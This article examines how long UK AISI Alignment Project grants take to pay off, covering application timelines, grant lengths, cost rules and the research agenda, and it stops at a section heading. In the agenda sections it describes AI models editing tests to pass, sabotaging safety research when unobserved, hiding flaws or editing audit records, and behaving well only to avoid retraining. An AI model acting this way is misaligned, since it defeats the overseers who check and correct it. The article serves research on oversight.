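# How long government alignment research programs take to pay off

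## What a payoff horizon is and what it is made of

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including when the systems are highly capable. It is needed because developers train modern AI models rather than writing out their behavior rule by rule. Training adjusts a model repeatedly until its outputs score well on some measure, and a model can score well for the wrong reasons. For example, a coding assistant rewarded for passing tests might learn either to write good code or to edit the tests, and developers could not tell which from the score alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, begins its agenda for grant applicants, *Our priority research areas*, with two questions: how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and how to stop systems from carrying out such actions even when they do attempt them. Work on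 both ranges from pure mathematics to experiments on current models.

Governments now pay for some alignment research through grants, mostly to universities and nonprofits. A grant's payoff horizon is the time from when the funding call opens until somebody uses the research to make AI systems safer.

In most sciences a late result is worth somewhat less than an early one. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) cites an estimate for British research on heart disease. If 17 years pass between the research and its use, the health gains amount to a return of 9% a year on the money spent. A 10-year delay raises the return to 13% and a 25-year delay lowers it to 6%, so the research pays off even when its results are used late. Delay may reduce the value of alignment research more. A method for supervising a new kind of AI system does no good while companies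 run such systems without it, and adopting it later cannot undo the harm from those years. Estimates of how much time researchers have depend on forecasts of AI progress, and forecasters disagree.

Research on AI also goes out of date while people are doing it. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) took 40 studies from the year to July 2026 and measured how old the newest AI model in each was when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for a journal. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so they aren't a representative sample of the field, but larger studies also found lags. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) covers 5,775 studies, in which the average lag had reached about a year and a half by mid-2026. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and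 Salahshoor (2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best model available at the time of testing. On a general index of AI capability, the median gap was about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing.

These are mostly studies of what AI can do, so their numbers shouldn't be applied directly to alignment. Iacono points out that claims go out of date at different speeds: a ranking of current models may be outdated by the next release, while a finding about how people use AI can last for years. Something similar is probably true of alignment work. A list of tricks that get past one model's safeguards could be worthless within months, but a proof about how a weak judge can check a stronger system's work holds for any system that meets its assumptions, no matter when it is built.

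### The formula

Three waits make up the horizon:

*payoff horizon = time to award + time to usable result + time to use*

Time to award runs from the opening of the call to the start of the funded work. During this period, researchers write their proposals, reviewers read them, and lawyers settle the contracts. Studies of research delays tend to leave it out. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found that much of this literature relied on publication dates, which are the easiest to find, so a slow grant or ethics process was less likely to show up in the totals. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, preferred to measure a study's time from when the researchers submitted their proposal. The opening of the call is earlier still, and it is the better starting point for comparing government programs because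 the funder chooses that date and most of the deadlines after it.

Time to usable result runs from the start of work to the first result that someone outside the team could act on, such as a training method with working code or evidence that a popular safety test does not work. Formal publication is a poor marker of this point because it can come years later. Hanney and colleagues reconstructed the history of screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms, which are dangerous swellings of the body's main artery. A community study began in 1984 and did not report until 1991, but the next stage of research, a randomized trial, had already begun in 1989. They therefore counted the community study as taking five years instead of seven. In AI, where preprints are common, the gap between a usable result and a journal article can easily be a year.

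Time to use is the delay between the result and its adoption by AI developers or regulators. A funder has the least control over this term, and its size depends heavily on what counts as use. Medical writers often repeat that research takes 17 years to reach practice. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, went back to the article from 2000 that most of them cite. The analysis in that article gave 15.6 years from a landmark study to the point where half of clinical practice followed the findings. Of that, 6.3 years went to getting the evidence into reviews and textbooks, and 9.3 to getting doctors to act on it. A threshold lower than half would have given a shorter delay. For alignment, the threshold could be one company trying a method on one model or every leading developer relying on it, and those events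 may be years apart. The delay also depends on urgency. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discusses how a path that supposedly takes 17 years could take 17 months for a vaccine.

Adding up the stages works for a single result followed from beginning to end, but not for typical values, even when they come from the same study. In a set of AIDS trials that Morris and colleagues list, the median time was 2.6 years from registration to completion, 1.4 years from completion to first submission, and 0.8 years from submission to publication. These medians add up to 4.8 years, but the median for the whole path was 5.5 years. Many results have no payoff horizon because nobody uses them. Of 649 French studies that had received ethics approval, only 59% had published any findings about five years later.

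In an invented example, a government opens a call for proposals on January 1, 2027, and a university team starts work on August 1 with an 18-month grant. Ten months later, the team posts a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users, along with the code. An AI company tests and adapts the method, then builds it into its next model nine months after that.

| Term | Ends | Months | Running total |
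|---|---|---|---|
| Time to award | August 1, 2027 | 7 | 7 |
| Time to usable result | June 1, 2028 | 10 | 17 |
| Time to use | March 1, 2029 | 9 | 26 |

The payoff horizon is 26 months. That sum does not include the grant's 18-month length. If the government had offered a 12-month grant and the team had still managed the same work, the horizon would have stayed at 26 months. If the work had started three months sooner, the horizon would have been 23 months. If the university had needed four months after the official start to hire a researcher, the company would not have had the method in its model until month 30.

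### Award length is not the payoff horizon

Award length, essentially a bookkeeping term, is the period for which a grant pays for work. *Chapter VI* of the US National Science Foundation's grant manual defines the award period as the time between a start date and an end date, and with few exceptions the grantee cannot charge costs incurred outside it. People treat award length as a measure of how patient a funder is, probably because the dates are easy to look up.

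A grant can be much shorter or much longer than the time its research takes to pay off. A mathematician might spend a six-month grant on a theorem about supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Developers might have no use for the theorem until they have such systems, ten years later. Another team might win a four-year grant and discover in its first year that a widely used safety test is easy to fool. If the team posts a paper and developers drop the test within weeks, the research has paid off with three years of funding left.

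Award length has some influence on the horizon because it affects which projects applicants choose. They propose work they can finish in the time on offer, and it is hard to persuade a good researcher to move to another city for a six-month job. Short awards therefore tend to attract projects with a short time to usable result. But they don't speed up the review before the project or the adoption after it, so a funder that wants results in use soon has to shorten those stages too.

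### The vocabulary of public grants

A funder begins by publishing a call, a notice that sets out the subject, the money available, who may apply and the deadline. (American agencies often call this a "solicitation".) Some calls first ask applicants for only an expression of interest, a short outline that lets the funder turn down unsuitable ideas before anyone has written a full proposal. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, for example, allowed applicants 500 words to describe the problem and their approach, and 200 for the budget.

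Full proposals usually go to a peer review panel of experts in the field, who advise the funder. The funder's own officials normally make the final decision. This can be slow. NSF aims to tell applicants the outcome within six months, according to its *How We Make Funding Decisions*.

The funder and the winning team's institution then sign an agreement, which often includes milestones, meaning work the team must complete or report on by certain dates. Milestones matter most when the funder pays in arrears, after the work or spending is done, because the institution has to cover salaries until the money comes. A large university can do that without much trouble, but a small nonprofit may not be able to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem with its Challenge Fund, a separate grant scheme. *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* explains that AISI originally planned to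 pay grantees only once their projects were complete. After hearing from applicants, AISI switched to monthly payments, still in arrears, to ease the strain on cash flow.

A public budget funds the agreement. Governments budget by financial year, which starts on April 1 in the UK and on October 1 for the US federal government (where the term is "fiscal year"). An appropriation is a legislature's permission for an agency to spend a given sum. The budget glossary of GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, defines it as authority to commit money, rather than cash set aside in the Treasury. Congress may grant this authority for one fiscal year, for several, or with no time limit. An agency with one-year authority must commit the money within that year, but it then has five more years to pay the bills, so a single year's budget can support a four-year grant.

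When a project runs late, a no-cost extension gives the team more time without more money. An NSF grantee may extend most grants once, by up to 12 months, if the original work needs it, but not just to use up leftover money. The extension does not extend the appropriation that funds the grant, so if a team keeps extending, its unspent funds can in principle lapse.

### Aim, award length and program lifetime

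Outsiders might infer a funder's horizon from at least three of its choices: the aim it states in the call, the length of the awards, and the number of years the program will issue new calls. Different officials may make these choices for different reasons, and the choices can suggest quite different horizons.

The stated aim of NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* program, for example, was foundational research leading to systems that are safe with high levels of confidence, which sounds like the work of a decade or more. Awards could last up to three or four years, depending on their size, but NSF planned new ones in only two fiscal years, 2023 and 2024. In the UK, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states no preference between immediate impact and longer-term effects, yet recommends projects of 6 to 24 months. After a first round of more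 than 60 projects, the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely.

The stated aim is the weakest evidence of the three, because a funder can easily say it welcomes long-term work, and the proposals its reviewers pick matter more. Award length is stronger evidence because it is set in a signed agreement, but it covers only the middle of the horizon. The program's lifetime matters mainly for promising but unfinished results. If a team needs two more years to turn a theorem into something a developer could run, and the program has closed, somebody else will have to pay for those years or the work will stop.

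## How the UK Alignment Project sets its grant lengths

The Alignment Project funds alignment research at universities, nonprofits and companies in any country. AISI leads it for a coalition of governments, companies and charities, and opened it to applicants on July 30, 2025 with £15 million. Some of the money comes from AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The original partners included the AI company Anthropic, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. AISI published a timetable for the first round in advance, so the plan can be compared with at least some of what happened.

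### The calendar of the first round

Researchers first had to send an expression of interest by September 10, including up to 500 words on what they would deliver and when. In its application guidance, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said it would announce a shortlist one week later. Each shortlisted team would then spend about four weeks improving its plan and budget with help from a research sponsor, who was an AISI expert, and submit a full application by October 15. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that judged these applications, because AISI did not want them arguing for their own teams. AISI planned to give its decisions between November 5 and 19. Winners would have two weeks to sign a funding agreement, and AISI hoped to hold a kick-off meeting within two weeks of signing.

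| Step | Planned date | Weeks after opening |
|---|---|---|
| Call opens | July 30, 2025 | 0 |
| Expressions of interest due | September 10 | 6 |
| Shortlist | September 17 | 7 |
| Full applications due | October 15 | 11 |
| Decisions | November 5 to 19 | 14 to 16 |
| Last day to sign | November 19 to December 3 | 16 to 18 |
| Work starts | December 3 to 17 | 18 to 20 |

(The last two rows assume that AISI sends each agreement on the day of its decision and that teams use all the time they have.)

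Taking 20 weeks to award a grant would be quick for a public funder. NSF's target is six months for the decision alone, and the contract comes after that.

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If AISI kept to its date for the shortlist, its reviewers assessed more than 100 applications a day. They shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and 60 of those won funding. The success rate was therefore about three in five for shortlisted applications and at most 7.5% overall. Rejecting most applications at the first stage saved teams a lot of work, because about 700 of them filled in only a short form and just 101 had to write a full proposal with a detailed budget.

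It is harder to say when the funded work began. The awards became public on February 20, 2026, more than 29 weeks after the call opened and three months after the last planned date for decisions. Neither the UK government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, nor AISI's own announcement gives signing or start dates. Ministers announced the awards at the end of an AI summit in India, together with news of new partners, so the publicity may have come weeks or months after AISI told the winners.

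Pages from two institutions narrow the dates a little. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research center in Tübingen, Germany, announced its award on February 10, so at least one team had its answer before the official date. King's College London's *Postdoctoral Research Associate in Mechanism Design for AI Alignment* (2026) advertises a job on a project that AISI selected and UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council (EPSRC) funds. The advertisement doesn't name the Alignment Project, but the description fits. King's posted it on February 24, 2026, with a start date no later than September 1 and a contract that runs to February 29, 2028.

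That end date would fit a two-year grant that began on March 1, 2026. If the grant did begin then, this project's time to award was seven months, compared with the four to four and a half months in AISI's plan, and its new researcher could have arrived as late as 13 months after the call opened. This is an inference from one project, and a team with its staff already in place may well have started in December. But it suggests that some awards came two months or more later than the 20-week plan called for, and that hiring could then add up to six more months.

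The size of the first round is also unclear. The February announcement added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, to the original £15 million, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described the resulting £27 million as the total funding available. AISI later wrote on the project's home page that over £27 million "were awarded" to over 60 projects. If so, the average grant was about £450,000. If the first round used only the original £15 million, the average was about £250,000, and £12 million was left for later rounds. AISI had promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the home page describes a similar program that year as unlikely. Some of the total may also be computing credits instead of cash.

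### How long AISI wanted projects to last

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) changed its advice on project length while researchers were writing their applications. In an FAQ published the day the fund opened, AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for all projects and said it would consider longer ones case by case. Two weeks later, on August 13, it limited that recommendation to projects it funded directly and recommended 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general.

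The second version also contains a question from an applicant who believed that projects should last 4 to 18 months, a range whose source is unclear. The AI Security Institute (AISI) answered the rest of the question but didn't correct the range. The spending rules still reflected the original advice. In *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, AISI gives 4 to 6 months as the expected length of every project and as its reason for refusing some kinds of cost.

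| Where the length appears | Months | Which projects |
|---|---|---|
| First set of answers, July 30 | 4 to 6 | All, with exceptions case by case |
| Second set of answers, August 13 | 4 to 6 | Those that AISI funds directly |
| Second set of answers, August 13 | 6 to 24 | The Alignment Project in general |
| An applicant's question | 4 to 18 | All |
| Cost guidance | 4 to 6 | All |

AISI did not explain why it wanted its own projects to be so short. One possible reason is the budget year. Four-month projects that started in early December would finish close to March 31, when the UK government's financial year ends, although six-month projects would not. Another possibility is that AISI copied the length from the paperwork for its smaller Challenge Fund. It evidently adapted the first set of answers from that fund, because they include a question about whether researchers turned down by AISI's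 earlier funds could reuse their applications "for the Challenge Fund", where AISI clearly meant the Alignment Project.

The recommended length fits badly with the size of the grants, which ran from £50,000 to £1 million, with more possible in some cases. The post at King's pays between £45,031 and £52,514 a year. At that rate, £1 million would cover the salaries of about 40 postdoctoral researchers for six months, or about 10 for two years, before pensions, overheads and other costs. Few university groups could find 40 suitable people and then let them go after six months. A grant near the maximum makes much more sense over two years, unless most of it goes on computing, which the project also offered separately.

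In practice AISI was flexible. The ELLIS Institute's award lasts two years, four times the longest recommended duration, and supports five full-time researchers studying whether AI models can tell when they are being tested. The institute names DSIT as the funder, so this appears to be the government's own money. The recommendation may still have had an effect. A team that needed two years might have taken the July advice literally and trimmed its plan or not applied at all, and the selection figures wouldn't show either.

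### One call, several funders

Grant lengths range from 6 to 24 months because AISI was not the only funder choosing projects. Applicants all used one government website and faced the same published criteria, and the form had no field for a preferred funder. Each member of the coalition could then review and score the full applications by its own criteria. Different members could therefore fund projects in the same round, and their usual grants differ in length.

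DSIT published a standard funding agreement, but only for the projects it funds itself, and warned that partners might use separate agreements with other conditions. EPSRC funds the project at King's, and four Canadian researchers got their money through a Canadian program, as the Alberta research institute Amii (2026) announced. AISI told for-profit companies that they might instead receive venture capital, in which an investor buys a share of the company. Such an investment has no end date comparable to a grant's. The investor makes money if the company grows, which may take many years, and will probably care more about a product that customers buy than about a paper that other researchers can use.

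Applicants had to propose a timeline before they knew who would fund them. An 18-month plan fit the coalition's advice but was three times the maximum AISI advised. Six months was the only length within both ranges, so it was the safest choice for a team that cared mostly about winning the money. It is unknown whether many teams reasoned this way, but a funder that wanted ambitious two-year proposals could have avoided the problem by letting applicants propose short and long versions of the same project.

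Adding funders may also explain part of the gap between the decisions planned for November and the public announcement, because funders have to agree on who pays for what. OpenAI, Microsoft and several others became partners by February 2026, months after the application deadline.

### How the small print shortens projects

Like award length, AISI's conditions on payment, equipment and staff push researchers toward quick work, even when a team has permission to take two years.

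AISI pays monthly in arrears, once the team has reported on its milestones. This is easiest for people who can finish something every few weeks. A team running experiments can usually divide its work this way, for example by building a test in the first month and running it on three models in the second. A mathematician trying to prove a theorem might have only failed attempts for five months and succeed in the sixth. AISI left some room for such cases. It agrees the milestones separately with each project and says reporting should be proportionate to the grant's length and value. It will also consider one payment in advance, but only in exceptional circumstances.

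The selection criteria also favor modest results. Each application had to meet all five criteria, including one AISI calls actionability, which requires clear, tangible outputs and a path to their use. Theory was eligible because research papers count as outputs. But theorists had to say before starting what results they would produce and when, which is easier to do honestly for a modest result than for a major one.

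The equipment rules are written for short projects. AISI won't pay for capital items meant for long-term use. Teams may buy minor equipment if they use it mainly for the project, but they have to subtract whatever it will still be worth at the end. If a lab buys a £4,000 workstation that loses a quarter of its value in six months, it can charge the grant £1,000. Over two years, the machine might lose most of its value, and the lab could then charge most of the price. AISI also wants software and data licenses to be in proportion to a project of 4 to 6 months, and allows a permanent license only if it costs less than a temporary one.

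For most university research, the conditions on people are probably more important. There are at least four:

- AISI does not pay for training, because it expects teams to have the necessary skills already.
- It pays PhD students for work within the project, but not for a full four-year PhD.
- The lead researcher must have an employment contract with the host institution for the whole grant.
- If the lead moves to another university, the agreement ends and the money does not follow.

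The ban on training partly conflicts with the fund's aim of attracting researchers from other fields. AISI invited researchers who had never considered alignment before, and it says the winning projects include work in economics, cognitive science and mathematics. A newcomer from one of these fields may need months of reading before producing anything useful. Salaries can cover that reading in practice, but it could take up half of a six-month project.

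PhD students do much of the long-term research in universities, and even a 24-month award pays for only half of a four-year degree. The university would have to find the rest of the money elsewhere before it could responsibly take on a student for the project. The rule on moving matters little for a six-month project, because few people change jobs in that time. Over two years the risk is considerable, especially for younger researchers on temporary contracts, which gives them a reason to propose short projects.

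A team that falls behind has little protection, so a cautious applicant would promise less. The team isn't allowed to budget for contingencies, and it has to complete everything within the period in the agreement. If it can't, a review follows, and the funder may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. AISI may provide additional funding but doesn't guarantee it. In its answers to applicants, AISI doesn't mention anything like NSF's no-cost extension.

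At AISI's webinar for applicants on August 11, the quick start drew more questions than any other condition. One person pointed out that starting two weeks after a decision on November 19 left no time to recruit anybody, and that every week of delay would shorten the project. Another asked whether it was wiser to budget for the existing professor's time than for a new postdoc. The advertisement from King's, for example, allowed two weeks for applications and then up to six months for the new person to arrive.

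AISI gave way on most of this. It told applicants that:

- a start soon after signing was a preference and not a requirement, and it would accommodate a start in March 2026 where possible;
- new faculty members who were still hiring could ask for a later start;
- teams could build recruitment time into their project plans, and it would not reject a strong proposal only because the team had to recruit;
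- where a project needed ethics approval, it would decide case by case whether funding could begin before the approval came.

An earlier version of the UK AI Security Institute's application guidance put the kick-off meeting "within 2 weeks" of signing. The institute added "ideally" before that phrase in the revised version, but the stricter wording remains in a later part of the document.

These concessions made the grants usable for teams that had to hire. They do not make the research pay off sooner, because those teams still have to hire people before they can do the work. Funding people who are already in post would be faster, and the original terms favored them. But that approach gives the money to established groups with spare staff rather than to the new groups the field needs if it is to grow.

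### AISI's two earlier funds

AISI had run two smaller funds before the Alignment Project, and their terms show how much its view of a suitable grant length had varied. The first was the Systemic Safety Grants, for work on protecting society and its infrastructure from the risks of AI rather than on the safety of the models themselves. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced the program at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 as the *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*. It said the call would follow shortly, but didn't open it until five months later.

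The planned schedule for the AI Safety Institute (AISI) grants was reasonably fast, at 16 weeks from opening to start, including the Christmas holidays. AISI's *Systemic Safety Grants* (2024) lists an opening on October 15, 2024, a deadline on November 26, a final decision by mid-January, and a start on February 5, 2025. AISI planned about 20 grants of up to £200,000, each to be spent over 12 months. The fund was £4 million at first and would later rise to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

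In *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), its answers to applicants, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) asked for research on how AI could harm social systems over the following two to five years. It described the 12-month grants as a first phase of exploratory work that would identify promising subjects for larger grants in a second phase. This is a sensible way to combine short awards with a longer horizon, provided that the second phase follows soon after the first. AISI gave no date for the second phase, so a team with good results after a year could not count on money to continue.

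The second fund, the Challenge Fund, opened on March 5, 2025 with £5 million for work on AI security and safety. Grants ran from £50,000 to £200,000. At first it had no single deadline, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed applications as they came in. AISI's *Grants* page lists a shortlisting decision in two to four weeks, then about two weeks of work with a sponsor, and a final decision within four weeks of the full application, for a total of 8 to 10 weeks. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* gives a slightly looser timeline, with successful projects "announced within 12 weeks".

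AISI's page gives no length for these grants. The notice on Contracts Finder (2025), a government website, lists April 1, 2026 as both the start and end date, so it doesn't show the length either. That date is the first day of a financial year, so an official may have entered it to mark when the money had to be spent, but that is a guess. The notice shows that the fund closed on August 1, 2025, two days after the Alignment Project opened. AISI encouraged unsuccessful applicants from both earlier funds to bring their projects to the new one.

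| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 15, 2024 | March 5, 2025 | July 30, 2025 |
| Initial funding | £4 million | £5 million | £15 million |
| Size of each grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Length | 12 months | Not given | 4 to 6 months (AISI), 6 to 24 (coalition) |
| Promised decision | 13 weeks after opening | 8 to 10 weeks after applying | 14 to 16 weeks after opening |
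| Planned start | 16 weeks after opening | Within 2 weeks of signing | 18 to 20 weeks after opening |

The Challenge Fund received over a hundred applications in its first three months. Researchers also complained, telling the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) how the program could be clearer, faster and more accessible, and AISI published a list of changes in response. The largest was the switch to monthly payment in arrears. AISI also published guidance on eligible costs, since many applicants had found the budget confusing. It updated its list of research priorities and held a second webinar, but none of these changes shortened the wait for a decision.

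The Alignment Project had monthly payments and cost guidance from the start, and it kept the two stages and the research sponsors. It went back to a fixed deadline, though, which let the partners choose from a single list and let AISI compare all the proposals. But a team that applied on the first day had to wait seven weeks to hear whether it was on the shortlist, whereas the Challenge Fund had promised that answer in two to four weeks.

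## What the Alignment Project pays for and when it could be used

Once a grant has started, the time left until it pays off depends mostly on what the research is about. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says the Alignment Project's general aim is to promote advanced AI systems that are safe, reliable and beneficial, which is compatible with almost any date. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) quotes AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who warned at the launch that alignment research was moving too slowly for the pace of AI development. It also quotes Nora Ammann of ARIA, a British agency for speculative research, who expected alignment problems to define "the next decade of AI adoption". Elsewhere, AISI calls alignment a "critical generational challenge". None of these statements includes a year by which the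 research has to be ready.

### The research agenda

The UK AI Security Institute arranged its agenda by academic discipline so that, for example, an economist could go straight to the economics questions. It ordered the disciplines roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, which is also a rough guide to how long users would have to wait for results, although there are exceptions.

Complexity theory, one of the project's more theoretical areas, is the study of how much computation a problem needs. AISI wants to apply it to scalable oversight, which means judging AI work that is too hard for people to judge directly. One proposed method is debate, in which two AIs argue about an answer, a human picks the winner, and training rewards it. Researchers hope the truth is easier to defend than a lie, but a dishonest debater can hide a flaw in an argument with so many steps that nobody finds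 it. A newer version, prover-estimator debate, avoids this under certain assumptions. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists ten open problems about debate, most of them about this version. For example, the AI that checks the argument needs more computing power than the AI that makes it, and AISI would like a protocol that needs less. A result would be a theorem or a better protocol, which other theorists would use first. Engineers at AI companies would then have to turn it into a training method.

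Learning theorists study why training produces one model and not another. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* points out that developers control only a few settings, such as the data and the learning rate, and have no good theory for predicting which model a training run will produce. The research could yield a measurable warning sign that a model is starting to hide its goals, or a limit on how fast further training weakens safe behavior. Developers could use either one during a run, before they had spent the rest of the budget. They could try out a warning sign almost immediately if it took little compute to measure. A theorem about small, simplified networks would take longer to use, because somebody would first have to check that it holds for large ones.

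The economics questions are about AIs that act strategically. Economists have long studied how to get useful information from people who might gain by lying, and UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks whether the same tools work on AIs. The research could produce a set of rules under which an AI does best by being honest, or a proof that no such rules exist. Companies could use either result to decide how far to trust one AI's report on another, and regulators could use it when writing requirements.

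Cognitive science is the main exception to the rule that theory-minded disciplines are slow to pay off. Companies train models partly on people's ratings, and raters make systematic mistakes, such as trusting an answer because it sounds confident. Psychologists have studied such errors for decades but have rarely applied their findings to ratings of long written answers. In *Cognitive Science*, UK AISI asks whether ratings improve if raters state how confident they are, discuss a case first, or take more time. A trial might take only a few months, and a company could change its instructions to raters soon afterward. AISI also suggests that people could play the parts of the AIs in protocols that current models can't carry out, which would reveal some flaws early. Some of the researchers AISI hopes to attract are already interested. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026), written for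 the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting, describes alignment as poorly understood and increasingly urgent.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. AISI's questions include whether several lie detectors together work better than one, and whether training a model to keep a secret makes the secret easier to find inside it. The users would be people with access to a model's internals, usually its developer and a few trusted testers.

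In the empirical part of its agenda, AISI wants researchers to build deliberately misaligned models, called model organisms, and see whether alignment methods can fix them. It also wants better evaluations, which it would use itself. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models act as research assistants inside an AI company and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. The models did little better than chance when asked to tell test transcripts from real ones. Still, Souly and colleagues warn that a model inclined to sabotage might do it only when it was confident of not being caught. If a grantee found a way to rule out such behaviour, AISI's testers could use the method without any company having to adopt it.

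### Why AISI funds theory, and the objections

The UK AISI alignment team explains why it funds theory in a separate research agenda. It wants what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which Shallow Review, a survey of the field, describes as proofs that a safety process will produce a system meeting some specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data and training time. Such a proof usually still allows a small error rate. Suppose a model gives bad answers 0.1% of the time and a company asks it a million questions. If the 1,000 errors fall at random, most will probably be harmless. But an advanced model might be able to choose where it fails and put all 1,000 errors where they do the most damage. Testing on a random sample would reveal the error rate but probably miss the pattern. AISI wants theory that covers this worst case.

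Several of the project's advisers agree. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, argues on the UK AISI page that provable guarantees are appropriate when a solution must withstand "optimization pressure" from a system that searches hard for loopholes.

AISI's other reason is that these areas are neglected. The Alignment Project told AI safety researchers, when presenting the agenda, that it had deliberately focused on areas their community underrates. This is a reasonable way to spend public money, since a grant does more good if nobody else would have paid for the work. But research in a neglected field also tends to take longer to become useful, because it has fewer half-finished results to build on.

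There has been little outside comment on the agenda. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short forum post from around the time of the launch, calls the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad" and the original £15 million not huge. The combination is a fair worry, because a small fund spread over many disciplines may not finish anything in any of them. AISI answers in its team's agenda that theory is only one part of the plan. It expects guarantees to be combined with other kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough.

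The record of scalable oversight so far is a bigger problem. Researchers proposed debate in 2018, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Eight years without documented use is a long time in AI. Low demand may be part of the reason, since a company gains little from an elaborate debate while its staff can still check the model's work. If so, adoption could speed up once staff can no longer do that. But the methods are also unfinished. AISI itself says that every existing debate protocol is insufficient in some way, and that a proof about how debaters behave at equilibrium applies only if training gets close enough to that equilibrium.

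Honesty may also be too narrow a target. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters can follow the rules and tell the truth but still disclose information in the transcript that they shouldn't. Even a perfect proof of honesty wouldn't prevent this, which supports AISI's view that a proof can't be the whole safety case.

### Scientist AI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) chose three of its 60 awards to illustrate the range of the portfolio. One went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is developing a system called Scientist AI. AISI describes the project as having two parts.

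The first part, "contextualization", keeps track of where each piece of web text came from and how trustworthy it is. An ordinary language model learns to continue whatever people have written, including lies and boasts. If a forum user writes that a drug cures cancer, the model might absorb the claim. When the source is attached, the model can treat the text as evidence that a forum user made the claim. It can then learn that people say false things without learning to say them.

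The second part splits reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and a verifier that checks them. Their exchanges are in ordinary language so people can follow them. LawZero also trains the verifier to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should judge claims without pursuing goals of its own, and so have no reason to deceive anybody.

To succeed within the grant, LawZero would have to show that a model trained on contextualized text learns less bad behavior than a similar model trained on the same text without the added context, and that it doesn't lose much ability. It would also have to show that the verifier still catches false hypotheses when the other component has learned to be persuasive. A readable exchange between the two components would not be enough to show this, because their explanations could be sensible but have little to do with how they reached their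 answers.

Even then, someone would have to repeat the result at a much larger scale, because a grant of around £1 million pays for far less training than a leading company's model receives. A company could adopt contextualization only when it next prepared training data for a new model. Bengio's approach to oversight also faces a theoretical obstacle. It relies on Bayesian inference, which means updating the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in, and no known method does this exactly and quickly for large networks of linked claims. AISI therefore expects that any guarantees will have to be weaker, such as a guarantee that nobody can tell the system's answers from the correct probabilities by looking at outcomes.

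Customer demand may be a further obstacle, because many customers want AI agents that take actions, which Scientist AI is meant not to do. Other companies might use its verifier sooner to check their own agents, since they could add it without replacing their main models.

### Mechanism and information design

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who specialize in mechanism design, the study of how to choose rules so that self-interested people produce a good outcome. They have also worked on information design, the study of how to choose who learns what. Their project applies both fields to AI.

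An invented example shows the kind of problem involved. A company asks an AI to check some code before release. The AI finds a flaw, but for some reason it wants the code released, and it values the release at *v*. If it reports the flaw, it gets 0. If it hides the flaw, the company discovers this with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *L*, such as a low score in training. Otherwise the AI gets *v*. Honesty pays when

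*pL ≥ (1 − p)v*

If the company audits one release in ten, the penalty has to be at least 9 when *v* is 1 and at least 45 when *v* is 5. A company that doesn't know its AI's goals must set the penalty high enough for the worst case or audit more often. If the AI has an ability the company doesn't know about, such as editing the audit records, then *p* is zero and no penalty is large enough.

Bergemann and his colleagues have already written a paper on this, which, according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, examines how to give AIs incentives for honesty and obedience when nobody knows their preferences or capabilities. The project will also look at "memory design" and at how an AI's behavior adapts to its users over time. A developer can make an AI forget past events, which an employer can't do with an employee. In the example above, an AI that forgot every previous release could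 not learn how often the company audits.

Existing theory is of limited help. UK AISI cites a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll that if an employer doesn't know what a worker can do, the best contract pays the worker a fixed share of the output. But Carroll assumed that the worker couldn't severely harm the employer, whereas AISI is worried about severe harm.

During the grant, the project would have to produce rules that work for a wide range of preferences and abilities, and show how much usefulness a company gives up in return. These results would be theorems about idealized agents, so experimenters would then have to test whether real models respond to incentives as the theorems assume. Training also changes a model's preferences, which has no close equivalent in ordinary economics, and a model that can predict this might behave well just to avoid being changed. AISI hopes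 that both policymakers and developers will use the work. Policymakers might use it first, because a regulator deciding how often to require audits can learn from a simple model without building it into software.

### Energy Conserving Descent

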